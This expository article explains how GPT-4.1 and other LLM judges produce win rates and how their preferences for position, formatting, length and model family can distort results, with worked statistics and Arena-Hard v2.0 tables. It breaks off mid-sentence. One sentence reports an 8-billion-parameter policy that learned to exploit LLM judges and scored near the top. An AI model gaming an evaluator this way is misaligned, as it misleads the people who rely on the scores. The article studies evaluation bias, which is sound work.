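# GPT-4.1 as a judge of language-model policies: how its preferences can distort win rates, and how researchers check them

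## How a judge turns two sets of answers into a win rate

In LLM-as-a-judge evaluation, one large language model (LLM) compares or scores the answers of other models. In the most common form, the judge receives a prompt and an answer from each of two models, then decides which answer is better. A model's win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers that model's answer, with a tie usually counting as half a win. GPT-4.1, a proprietary model from OpenAI, became a common judge after April 2025.

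When we say a judge "prefers" a kind of answer, we mean that its verdicts regularly favor it. These preferences can concern an answer's form, such as its length, markdown or tone, as well as its content, and they all affect the win rate. A policy may therefore have a high win rate because its answers are better or because they suit the judge.

### Why researchers hand the comparison to a model

Researchers call the models being compared "policies", a term from reinforcement learning, where a policy is the rule by which an agent picks an action in a given state. For a language model, the state is the prompt and the action is the text it writes, so the RLHF Book's *Definitions* represents a policy as a probability distribution over completions, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the completion and $\theta$ the model's weights. Two policies may be the same base model with different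 fine-tuning. Because a policy is a distribution, it can answer the same prompt differently each time.

When a task has a checkable answer, such as a sum or a program that must pass tests, a script can score the policies. Many requests to chatbots have no such answer. For example, one prompt in MT-bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, asks for an engaging travel blog post about Hawaii. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the first systematic study of language models as judges, explained why older tools fail here. Rules that recognise a good post are extremely hard to write, and the metrics BLEU and ROUGE measure similarity to a reference text, which a good post need not resemble.

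Tests with fixed answers also miss much of what fine-tuning changes. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on about 3,000 selected conversations. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3, while its average score from GPT-4 on MT-bench rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10. They interpreted this as evidence that a small dataset can quickly teach a model a style that GPT-4 prefers, and perhaps people too. GPT-4's scores therefore reflected a change that MMLU largely missed, but that change may have been partly one of style.

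People can compare open-ended answers, but this is slow and costly. Zheng and colleagues needed 58 labellers, mostly graduate students, to collect about 3,000 votes. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, put the cost of evaluating one model on 500 prompts with an LLM judge at about 20 dollars.

Researchers justified replacing human judges with GPT-4 by measuring how often the two agreed. Leaving ties aside, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of MT-bench votes, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. With ties included, the figures fell to 66% and 63%. These averages combine pairs of models that differ greatly in quality with pairs that are close. GPT-4's agreement with people was nearly 100% when one model was far better and about 70% when the two were close. Comparisons between two fine-tuned versions of one model are often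 near the lower end of that range.

### GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, at first only through its API, the interface other programs use to send requests to a model (Willison, 2025, *GPT-4.1*). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.1 in the API* advertised better coding, long-document work and instruction following, and reported early testers' remark that the model could be more literal than its predecessors. Literalness is useful in a judge that must apply written instructions.

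GPT-4.1 is a non-reasoning model, so it replies without a separate reasoning stage, although a judge prompt can still ask it to explain itself before giving a verdict. OpenAI's *GPT-4.1* page lists a price of $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. At those rates, a thousand verdicts, each with 3,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, cost about $10.

The same page lists a snapshot, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, which is a dated version that OpenAI keeps fixed so that teams working months apart can use the same judge. OpenAI has scheduled its shutdown for 14 January 2027. GPT-4.1 is the default judge in the second version of the Arena-Hard benchmark, according to *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026).

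### One evaluation, step by step

Suppose a team has fine-tuned policy A and wants to compare it with baseline B, a fixed model that every policy is tested against. Testing 20 policies against one baseline takes 20 pairings instead of the 190 needed to compare them all with one another.

The team picks a set of prompts, say 500, and collects an answer from A and an answer from B for each one. A script then pastes each prompt and its two answers into a judge prompt, a template that labels the answers neutrally ("Assistant A", "Assistant B"), states what the judge should consider, and sets the format of the verdict. The judge may pick one answer or declare a tie, or it may grade its preference on a scale. Li and colleagues used a five-step scale, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, and had the judge write its own solution first.

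In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) varied the parts of such a pipeline while keeping the same judge, and found that the baseline and the judge template affected the outcome most. The team could also use pointwise scoring, where the judge marks each answer on its own. Zheng and colleagues warned that this can miss subtle differences between two answers, and that absolute marks are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes.

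The next step is the position swap, in which the judge sees each pair of answers in both orders. Zheng and colleagues tested this on pairs of nearly equal quality, made by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65% of pairs, favoured whichever answer came first on 30%, and favoured whichever came second on 5%. GPT-3.5 as a judge was consistent on 46% of pairs, and Claude-v1 on 24%.

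If the consistent verdicts split evenly, as they should between two samples from the same model, a policy whose answers always came first would win 32.5% of comparisons through those verdicts and another 30% through verdicts that favour the first answer, giving it a 62.5% win rate over its equal. Judging each pair in both orders corrects for this. Under the stricter rule of Zheng and colleagues, an answer wins only if the judge prefers it both times, and inconsistent verdicts count as ties. Randomising the order also works, on average, when there are many prompts.

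What remains is to add up. Let $s_i$ be policy A's score on prompt $i$: 1 for a win, ½ for a tie, 0 for a loss. Over $n$ prompts the win rate is

$$\hat{W} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i = \frac{\text{wins} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{n}.$$

### How precise the number is

Another 500 prompts would have given a somewhat different win rate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the prompts as a random draw from a much larger imagined pool, which allows a textbook estimate of the standard error:

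$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-\hat{W})^2}, \qquad \text{or, without ties,} \qquad SE = \sqrt{\frac{\hat{W}(1-\hat{W})}{n}}.$$

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it.

With 300 wins and 200 losses, the win rate is 60%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4/500} \approx 0.0219$, and the interval runs from about 55.7% to 64.3%. A result of 250 wins, 100 ties and 150 losses also gives 60%, but the interval is slightly narrower, 56.2% to 63.8%, because a tie's half-point is closer to the average score than a win or a loss is. The formula above assumes no ties, so using it here would slightly overstate the uncertainty.

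A worse mistake is to make the interval too narrow by counting both verdicts from a position swap separately. The team has 1,000 verdicts after the swap, and putting $n = 1{,}000$ into the formula shrinks the interval to between 57.0% and 63.0%. But the two verdicts on each prompt concern the same pair of answers and mostly agree, so they carry far less information than verdicts on two separate prompts would. The team should average them within each prompt first, or use clustered standard errors. On one reading-comprehension test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the clustered error was three times the naive one.

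Such mistakes seem common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's (2026) finding that the standard errors in typical LLM evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If the 4.3-point margin of error in the example above were understated by that much, the real margin would be 7 to 11 points.

Part of the noise comes from the policies themselves. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these statistics, when a model samples its answers at random, its score can change between runs by more than the reported gap between two models. Sampling several answers per prompt and averaging their scores reduces this noise, but not the noise that comes from which prompts the team happened to choose.

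Often the team wants to compare two new policies that have each been judged against the baseline. Suppose A scored 60% and C scored 56% on the same 500 prompts. If the team treats the two results as independent, the 4-point gap has a margin of error of about 6.1 points. Miller recommends calculating the difference on each prompt, because policies tend to do well or badly on the same prompts. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the margin falls to 4.3 points, which is still too wide to show that A is better than C.

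Leaderboards face a further complication, since their models may have met different opponents. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes the problem for Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public vote between two anonymous models: a plain average of win rates ignores how strong the opponents were. The usual remedy is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It assigns each policy $i$ a strength $\beta_i$ and sets

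$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i}+e^{\beta_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_i-\beta_j)}}.$$

A computer then finds the strengths that best fit all the recorded verdicts. With a single baseline, they can be calculated by hand. A policy with a 60% win rate has odds of 1.5 to 1, which puts its strength $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$ above the baseline's. A policy with a 70% win rate is 0.85 above the baseline. The model therefore predicts that the second policy would beat the first about 61% of the time, even though the judge never compared them directly. This assumes that one number is enough to describe each policy's strength. Feuer and colleagues point out that preferences between texts need not be transitive (A can beat B, and B beat C, while C beats A), and in that case the choice of baseline can change the ranking.

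All of these calculations describe sampling noise, and none of them touches a constant error in the judge. Suppose that readers would have given policy A 57%, and that GPT-4.1's taste for its layout supplied the other three points. With 500 prompts the interval, 55.7% to 64.3%, still contains 57%. With 5,000 prompts and the same win rate it narrows to between 58.6% and 61.4%, and no longer does. If $b$ is the judge's constant bias and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the score on a single prompt, the expected squared error of the win rate is

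$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n},$$

and more prompts shrink only the second term.

### When a preference for a style is a bias

Installation instructions are easier to follow as six numbered steps than as one paragraph, so a judge that picks the numbered version has made no mistake. A preference for a style becomes a bias when it moves verdicts away from what researchers want the win rate to measure, and researchers can't tell from the verdicts alone whether it does.

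Feuer and colleagues tried to find out what drives a judge's verdict by asking judges to score five criteria separately as well as give an overall preference. Across four judges, which did not include GPT-4.1, the style score correlated almost perfectly with the overall score (0.999), while the conciseness score hardly correlated with it (0.11). This suggests that style influences the judges' overall scores, but doesn't prove it. Better answers may also be better written, or the judges may have simply repeated their overall score as the style score. To tell whether style biases the judges, researchers need a measure of quality that doesn't come from the judge.

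The obvious check is to compare the judge with human labels. People compare a sample of the same answers, and researchers look for systematic differences between their choices and the judge's. This fits when the win rate is a stand-in for human preference. But people also have tastes in style, so a judge can match them closely and still favor polished answers over true ones.

Tasks with verifiable answers avoid that problem. Feuer and colleagues compared rankings of eight leading models and found that Arena-Hard, which is scored by an LLM judge, correlated at 0.81 with the public votes of Chatbot Arena but only at 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of tests with known answers. The public votes correlated with those tests at only 0.65 and 0.68, respectively. These correlations are rough because they are based on only eight models. Still, the same judge can look sound against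 one standard and poor against another, so a claim of bias has to name the standard used.

The most direct check is to give the judge two answers with the same content in different forms. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing a numbered list and lengthened each by putting a reworded copy of the list before the original, which added no information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred it 9% of the time. The padding was clearly worthless, so no human readers were needed to confirm it. When the change of form might be useful, as with headings, the test proves only that form changed the verdict, and people must decide whether it should have.

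Feuer and colleagues altered either the form or the facts of one strong policy's answers and measured how much its score fell, with gpt-4o-mini as judge. Reversing one important fact in each answer lowered the score by 13%. Compressing the answers as far as possible, with instructions to keep every factual claim, lowered it by 63%, and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96%. The 13% figure probably reflects both how little weight the judge gives to factual errors and how many it fails to detect. These figures don't carry over to GPT-4.1. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the bias towards long answers differs between model families, and that a correction tuned to one provider's judge may not work for another's.

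### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

How much harm a judge's error does depends on where it falls. The Bradley–Terry formula makes this easy to see if each policy gets, besides its strength $\beta$, a bonus $t$ for how well its style suits the judge:

$$P(\text{judge prefers A to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-[(\beta_A-\beta_B)+(t_A-t_B)]}}.$$

Random error is the mildest kind of judge error. If the judge flips one verdict in ten at random, a true win rate of 60% becomes 58%. The flips pull the result towards 50% and make a real difference harder to detect, but over enough comparisons the better policy still comes out ahead.

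A bias shared by both policies cancels out, because only the difference $t_A - t_B$ enters the formula. If the judge favours headings and both policies use them equally, neither gains. But the bias does inflate win rates when each policy is compared with a baseline that lacks the favoured style. Suppose two policies would win 50% and 60% of comparisons against the baseline on quality alone, and both get a style bonus of 0.4. Their win rates become 60% and 69%. The order is still right, but the first policy's 60% reflects the style bonus, not better quality than the baseline.

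A bias that favours one policy can reverse the result. Suppose A's win rate should be 45%, but the judge gives A's style a bonus of 0.6 that B does not get. The judge then reports 60% for A, the same figure as in the worked example, with the same reassuring interval. Researchers try to estimate and remove this one-sided bias with remedies such as style control (a regression that estimates the win rate at equal style) and correction with human labels.

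OpenAI came across unequal errors of this sort when it launched GPT-4.1. MultiChallenge, a test of multi-turn conversations, used GPT-4o as its grader, but OpenAI found that GPT-4o often mis-scored answers. On the samples its staff inspected, the reasoning model o3-mini graded more accurately. Switching to o3-mini raised GPT-4.1's score from 38.3% to 46.2% and GPT-4o's from 27.8% to 39.9%, so GPT-4.1's lead shrank from 10.5 points to 6.3. If o3-mini was the better grader, GPT-4o's errors had lowered its own score more than GPT-4.1's, the opposite of what one would expect from a judge that favours its own answers.

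## Arena-Hard v2.0, the benchmark that made GPT-4.1 a default judge

Arena-Hard was built to tell strong models apart. MT-bench gave non-overlapping confidence intervals for only 22.6% of the possible pairs among 20 leading models. In April 2024, *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues) introduced Arena-Hard-Auto v0.1, which raised that share to 87.4% by using harder prompts.

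The Arena-Hard pipeline started with 200,000 queries that people had typed into Chatbot Arena, removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and non-English text, and sorted the rest into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4-Turbo then counted how many of seven qualities each prompt had, such as specificity, domain knowledge and a need for problem-solving. The pipeline removed prompts with fewer than six qualities and topics whose prompts had a low average count. The final 500 prompts include two from each of 250 remaining topics.

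This selection greatly affects how closely the benchmark matches human preferences. In their later paper, Li and colleagues compared the benchmark's ranking of 20 models with the ranking from Chatbot Arena's human votes. They used the Spearman rank correlation, which is 100% when two rankings are identical. Arena-Hard reached 94.7%, while two random samples of 500 Chatbot Arena prompts reached only 64.7% and 72.5%. Because GPT-4-Turbo both picked the prompts and judged the answers, they had Llama-3-70B, a model from Meta, pick the prompts instead. On a smaller set of 10 models, both versions had a correlation of 96.4% with the human votes.

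The baseline in 2024 was GPT-4-0314, an older OpenAI model. GPT-4-Turbo judged every pair of answers in both orders on the five-step scale, so each model received 1,000 verdicts. Li and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to all the verdicts, then converted each model's estimated strength into a win rate against the baseline. To get confidence intervals, they repeated this on 100 random resamples of the verdicts.

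Arena-Hard counts a strong verdict for more than a slight one, so a model's score can differ from the share of prompts it wins. Suppose a policy wins 200 prompts by strong verdicts and loses 300 by slight ones. Its plain win rate is 40%, but if a strong verdict counts three times as much as a slight one, its score is 600 out of 900, or 67%. Two judges can therefore pick the same winner on every prompt and still produce different scores if one gives strong verdicts more often.

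### What v2.0 contains

Version 2.0, from 2025, has two sets of prompts with different baselines. Liu and colleagues describe the larger set, "hard prompt", as 500 challenging queries from real users, including open-ended software engineering problems and maths questions. Its baseline is OpenAI's o3-mini. The other set has 250 creative-writing prompts, with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash as the baseline. Scores on one set can't be compared with scores on the other.

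The judge again uses the five-step scale. Both judge templates have it find and correct mistakes, then consider whether each answer is helpful, relevant and concise, and finally look for creativity and missing information. Only the hard-prompt template has the judge write its own answer first and compare both answers with it. This should help the judge notice errors, but it may also give an advantage to a policy that approaches problems the way GPT-4.1 does.

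The benchmark has two default judges, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5. Liu and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 because its clearer versioning makes results more stable and easier to reproduce. The name "Gemini 2.5" is less specific than GPT-4.1's dated snapshot, since Google released previews of Gemini 2.5 Pro before the final version. *Arena-Rank*, which presents the rating software of Chatbot Arena's operator, LMArena, lists the March preview at 1098, the May preview at 1075 and the final version at 1124. On the usual Elo scale, the 49-point gap between the May preview and the final version means that voters would prefer the final version's answer about 57% of the time. These ratings measure Gemini's answers, not its verdicts, but a model whose answers changed that much may well have changed as a judge too.

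Even a fixed version of a judge gives slightly different scores from run to run. Li and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge the same model three times at temperature 0, which is meant to minimise randomness, and got scores of 23.05, 22.93 and 22.75. Fixing the version keeps these differences small but doesn't remove bias.

### How developers took it up

Qwen, Alibaba Cloud's model team, released six updated models between 21 July and 6 August 2025, all with names ending in 2507. On the model card for Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, the largest of those that answer without a reasoning stage, Qwen reported an Arena-Hard v2 score of 79.2, up from 52.0 for its predecessor. Qwen noted under the table that GPT-4.1 judged the win rates "for reproducibility".

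The same card shows how far GPT-4.1's verdicts can differ from results on tests with known answers. GPT-4o scored 61.9 on Arena-Hard v2 and Claude Opus 4 scored 51.5, but Claude led 74.6 to 63.7 on LiveBench. Qwen's new model was less than a point ahead of Claude on LiveBench and almost 28 points ahead on Arena-Hard. GPT-4.1 may have rewarded real qualities that LiveBench doesn't measure, or it may have favored the writing style of GPT-4o and Qwen. Qwen doesn't state which set of prompts its Arena-Hard figure covers, or whether the figure includes the benchmark's adjustment for length and markdown. That adjustment lowers Gemini 2.5's hard-prompt score from 70.1 to 55.9.

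Convenience probably also helped GPT-4.1 spread as a judge. Liu and colleagues compared their own policies with 28 models that the benchmark's maintainers had already scored. Anyone who wants to compare new policies with those scores has to use the same judge.

### The same answers under another judge

The 2024 version shows how much a change of judge can matter. Li and colleagues scored nine models with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and again with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, using the same prompts and baseline both times.

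| Model | Family | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Claude 3 Opus as judge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-0125-preview | OpenAI | 78.0 | 76.3 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 60.4 | 71.8 | +11.4 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Anthropic | 46.8 | 63.6 | +16.8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Anthropic | 41.5 | 56.1 | +14.6 |
| GPT-4-0613 | OpenAI | 37.9 | 30.6 | −7.3 |
| GPT-3.5-0613 | OpenAI | 24.8 | 34.7 | +9.9 |
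| Mixtral 8x7B (labelled 8x22B) | Open model | 23.4 | 34.8 | +11.4 |
| Yi-34B-Chat | Open model | 23.1 | 46.6 | +23.5 |
| Starling-LM-7B-beta | Open model | 23.0 | 45.0 | +22.0 |

The Mixtral row is probably mislabeled, because in the main leaderboard the smaller Mixtral model scores 23.4 and 8x22B scores 36.4.

Most of these changes are far larger than the sampling error, which was about two or three points either way with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku went from losing to the baseline to beating it. GPT-4-0613 fell from fifth place to last. GPT-4-0125-preview's lead over Claude 3 Opus shrank from 17.6 points to 4.5, though Claude 3 Opus as judge still ranked the OpenAI model above itself. The rank correlation between the two columns is only 68%.

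The three Claude models gained 14.3 points on average, the three OpenAI models 0.3, and the three open models 19.0. Each judge favouring its own family could explain the gap between the Claude and OpenAI models, but not the open models' gain, since they don't come from Anthropic. The baseline, GPT-4-0314, is an OpenAI model and may account for part of that gain. If Claude 3 Opus rates its answers lower than GPT-4-Turbo does, every model compared with it gains.

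The judges' difference in severity is another likely cause. Li and colleagues read cases where the judges disagreed and found that Claude 3 Opus rarely called one answer significantly better. It often treated errors in code or maths as minor, while GPT-4-Turbo penalised the same errors heavily. Since strong verdicts carry extra weight, a lenient judge pulls scores towards 50, which fits the rise of the weaker open models. Leniency can't explain why Claude 3 Opus moved further above 50, or why Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku crossed it.

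The two judges looked much more alike on individual verdicts. They didn't contradict each other on 80% of judgements, meaning their verdicts were at most one step apart on the five-step scale. A researcher who checked only that figure might have expected the leaderboards to match.

### Quality and favour in GPT-4.1's table

Liu and colleagues published the v2.0 scores under GPT-4.1. These are the figures for some OpenAI and Google models, after the adjustment for style:

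| Model | Developer | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | OpenAI | 86.8 | 92.4 |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 77.4 | 77.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 60.6 | 78.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | OpenAI | 51.3 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4.5 preview | OpenAI | 44.4 | 68.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 | Google | 55.9 | 85.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 51.1 | 75.7 |

On hard prompts, GPT-4.1 scored its own answers 4.7 points above those of Gemini 2.5. This gap could mean that GPT-4.1 gives its own answers no bonus and is slightly the better policy on these prompts, in which case it would win about 55% of direct comparisons. It could also mean that the two policies are equally good and GPT-4.1 gives its own answers a bonus of about 0.2 in the Bradley–Terry formula. Both explanations fit the table exactly, because the verdicts depend only on the sum of strength and bonus. More verdicts from GPT-4.1 would measure that sum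 more precisely but would not show how much of it is bonus.

The table doesn't show that GPT-4.1 is a fair judge. GPT-4.1 placed o3 26 points above itself, but a judge can recognise a much stronger policy and still favour models from its own family, and o3 is also an OpenAI model. Gemini 2.5's lead over GPT-4.1 in creative writing doesn't rule out bias either. A constant bonus for OpenAI models can't by itself explain why the lead changes hands between the two sets, so something else must vary with the task, which could be the quality of the answers or GPT-4.1's preferences among them.

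The effect of such a bonus would also depend on the baseline. On hard prompts, where the baseline comes from OpenAI, a bonus shared by all OpenAI models would lower Google's scores without changing OpenAI's. In creative writing, where the baseline comes from Google, it would raise OpenAI's scores without changing Google's. A high score may also come from exploiting the judge rather than from quality or family. A policy with 8 billion parameters that had learned to exploit LLM judges scored 86.2 on the hard prompts, just below o3.

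Human voters favor o3 over Gemini 2.5 less often than GPT-4.1 does. If we treat GPT-4.1's hard-prompt scores as ordinary win rates, o3 would beat Gemini 2.5 about 84% of the time with the adjustment for style and 64% without it. In LMArena's ratings, which are based on human votes, the final Gemini 2.5 Pro has 1124 points and o3 has 1079, which means that voters would choose o3 about 44% of the time.

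Some of this conflict may come from differences in the prompts. Voters write their own, and by Li and colleagues' count, only about 18% of Chatbot Arena queries have at least six of the seven qualities used to select hard prompts. The version of Gemini also matters, since the Arena-Hard table lists only "gemini-2.5" and voters rated the May preview slightly below o3.

Comparing GPT-4.1's scores with the votes doesn't suggest a simple bonus for OpenAI models either. LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1451 and GPT-4.5 preview at 1441, nearly a tie. GPT-4.1's hard-prompt scores imply that Gemini 2.5 would beat GPT-4.5 preview 61% of the time. So GPT-4.1 rated o3 higher than the voters did and GPT-4.5 preview lower, though both come from OpenAI. One possible explanation is that o3 is a reasoning model and GPT-4.5 isn't, and that reasoning helps more on hard prompts than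 on the questions people usually bring to Chatbot Arena.

### How well the rankings match human votes

Li and colleagues advertise a 98.6% correlation between Arena-Hard and human preference rankings. They measured it on the 2024 prompts with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, after adjusting both the judge's verdicts and the human votes for style. Without the adjustment, the correlation with Chatbot Arena's English votes was 93.2%. It rose to 96.7% when they used only votes on hard English prompts, which resemble the benchmark more closely. None of these measurements used GPT-4.1 or the v2.0 prompts.

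The benchmark's agreement with human voters depends heavily on the judge. On the same 500 prompts, the correlation with the English votes was 95.2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 77.0% for Claude 3 Opus and 70.5% for Llama-3-70B. Combining GPT-4-Turbo with Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 96.5%. On average, GPT-4-Turbo alone had placed OpenAI's models 0.6 ranks higher than voters did and Anthropic's 0.8 ranks lower. The pair placed OpenAI's models 0.4 ranks lower than voters did and Anthropic's 0.4 ranks higher. These averages cover only five OpenAI models and four from Anthropic, so one or two swaps in rank could have produced them.

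A high rank correlation can also hide many errors between neighbours. For $n$ models without ties, the Spearman correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. Suppose a judge ranks 20 models and gets nine separate pairs of neighbours the wrong way round. Each swap moves two models by one place, so the sum is 18 and the correlation is $1 - 108/7980$, or 98.6%. The judge would match the advertised figure while misordering nine of the ten pairs made up of first and second, third and fourth, and so on.

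Li and colleagues knew of this weakness and proposed a stricter measure. For each pair of models that human votes separate with confidence, a benchmark scores +1 if it confidently gives the same order, −1 if it confidently gives the opposite order, and 0 if it can't separate the two. The agreement score is the average over these pairs. MT-bench's rank correlation with the votes was 89.9%, but its agreement score was only 26.6%. Arena-Hard's agreement score was 90.9%.

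This is much better evidence that the benchmark works, but it still comes from models of very different strength. The 20 models had Arena-Hard scores from 8.6 to 82.6, and the comparison leaves out pairs too close for the human votes to separate. Two fine-tuned versions of one model usually differ by only a few points, so a style bonus too small to change the full ranking much can decide which version wins.

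The 2024 comparison of judges illustrates how fragile such close results are. GPT-4-Turbo placed GPT-3.5-0613, Mixtral, Yi and Starling within 1.8 points of one another, with GPT-3.5-0613 first. Claude 3 Opus spread the same four models over almost 12 points and put GPT-3.5-0613 last.

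## Formatting and length: the same content in a different form

A judge that favours headings and bullet points may be favouring better-organised answers. To find out, researchers compare answers that differ only in form. Sadman Kabir Soumik, an independent researcher, did this in *Judging the Judges* with 50 questions, ten each from maths, coding, factual knowledge, instruction following and creative writing. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote every answer in two versions, one in markdown and one in plain prose. Five judges compared each pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

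Soumik's bias score is the gap between two shares of the verdicts:

$$b = P(\text{prefers markdown}) - P(\text{prefers prose}).$$

A score of 0 means the judge favors neither format, and a score of 1 means it always picks markdown. If a tie counts as half a win, a score of $b$ gives the markdown version a win rate of $(1+b)/2$. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 0.76 therefore means an 88% win rate for markdown answers over plain answers with the same content.

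| Judge | Bias score | Win rate of markdown | Markdown chosen on the 30 pairs people also judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | 88% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | 86% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | 84% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | 70% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | 55% | 53% |
| Two people | – | – | 57% |

The last column is Soumik's check on whether markdown makes answers easier to read. He and a volunteer each judged 30 of the pairs. One chose markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%, and they agreed on only 53% of pairs, which is close to chance. Soumik discarded the answers of a third person, who always picked the first response. He put the margin of error on their combined 57% at about 13 points. Even a true figure of 70% would be far below Gemini 2.5 Pro's 97%, but it would be close to Llama's 73%, so the evidence that Llama favors markdown more than people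 do is weak.

A larger human check suggests that people like structure more than Soumik's two annotators did. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built matched pairs of answers for five features, including length and lists, and collected three human votes on each of 100 pairs per feature. The models they tested preferred the list version 89.5% of the time. Reward models, which score answers during fine-tuning, disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the list pairs, the lowest rate among the five features. People must therefore have chosen the list in most pairs too.

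The preference for markdown also depends on the subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown in all of Soumik's maths comparisons, but scored only +0.25 and 0 on creative writing. GPT-4o's average score was small, but it favoured markdown on factual questions (+0.40) and disfavoured it on creative writing (−0.45). Each of these scores comes from only ten pairs, but markdown did better on technical subjects than on creative writing with nearly every judge. A policy that formats heavily would probably gain more on a set of technical prompts than on a mixed one.

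### Which elements a judge rewards

Markdown is a bundle of features, and Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested several separately. They took answers that contained a feature, removed it, and asked GPT-4 Turbo to compare the two versions. With 200 pairs per feature, the version that kept the feature had these win rates:

| Feature | Win rate with GPT-4 Turbo as judge |
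|---|---|
| Bold text | 89.5% |
| Affirmative tone | 88.75% |
| Links | 87.25% |
| Emoji | 86.75% |
| Exclamation marks | 80.5% |
| Lists | 75.75% |

GPT-4 Turbo strongly favoured bold text in one experiment, while GPT-4o barely favoured markdown in another. Both are OpenAI models, so knowing that OpenAI made GPT-4.1 isn't enough to predict its formatting preferences. Because the two experiments used different answers and different edits, they don't prove that GPT-4o is fairer than GPT-4 Turbo.

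Zhang and colleagues also compared how often winning and losing answers in existing data contained bold text. In Chatbot Arena's human votes, 7.6% of winning answers and 4.5% of losing ones did. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 prompts where GPT-4 compares each model's answers with GPT-4's own, the figures were 42.8% and 16.8%. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the matched pairs, because stronger models may also use more bold text.

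Some of a judge's preference for formatting probably comes from its training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that in a widely used dataset for training reward models, people chose the answer with a list-like structure 65.5% of the time when only one of the two answers had it. It takes little data to teach a model such a preference. When Zhang and colleagues added examples in which the answer with bold text always won, amounting to 0.7% of a training set, the resulting reward model's preference for bold rose from 57.5% to 88%. Developers of proprietary judges rarely publish their preference data, so outsiders have to measure these preferences from the judges' verdicts.

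### Padding and completeness

Longer answers are sometimes padded and sometimes more complete, and Soumik tested the two cases separately. For padding, he used 50 pairs, each with a short answer and an expanded version that added elaboration but no new facts. The short answers averaged 64 words and the expanded ones about 178. He scored the judges as before, with positive scores showing a preference for the longer answer. Llama scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24, GPT-4o −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. With 50 pairs, the margin of error can be as large as 0.27, so only the first two scores clearly differ from zero.

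The completeness test paired each of 25 thorough answers with a version cut to about 40% of its length. All five judges correctly preferred the full answer, in 88% to 100% of pairs. A researcher who knew only how often a judge picks the longer answer could not tell whether its preference was correct or mistaken.

GPT-4o's neutrality on padding may not apply to ordinary answers. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of human preferences between long answers to questions, GPT-4o disagreed with people in 419 test cases. It picked the longer answer in 248 of them and the shorter in 171. This looks like a mild preference for longer answers, although the split also depends on how often people chose the shorter one.

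### The evidence on GPT-4.1

None of these matched-pair experiments included GPT-4.1. One other study did, but the answers it used differed in content as well as form.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges on 2,391 comparisons from MT-bench and calculated the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict. It was close to zero for GPT-4.1 (0.0026) and did not exceed 0.011 for any judge. They concluded that length bias has become a much smaller problem since 2023, but warned that they used only one judge prompt.

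Those near-zero correlations with length are hard to accept at face value. Zhang and colleagues found that people's preferred answers in Chatbot Arena average 192 words and their rejected ones 160, so a judge that agrees with people on similar material should show some correlation with length even if it has no bias. With 2,391 comparisons, sampling error should scatter the correlations by about 0.02, but all 21 fall between 0.0004 and 0.0103. A correlation near zero could also arise if a judge disliked length and the longer answers were better. Norman and colleagues didn't test formatting.

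Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, offer a way to compare any judge with people directly. They model the judge's leaning on a pair of answers as

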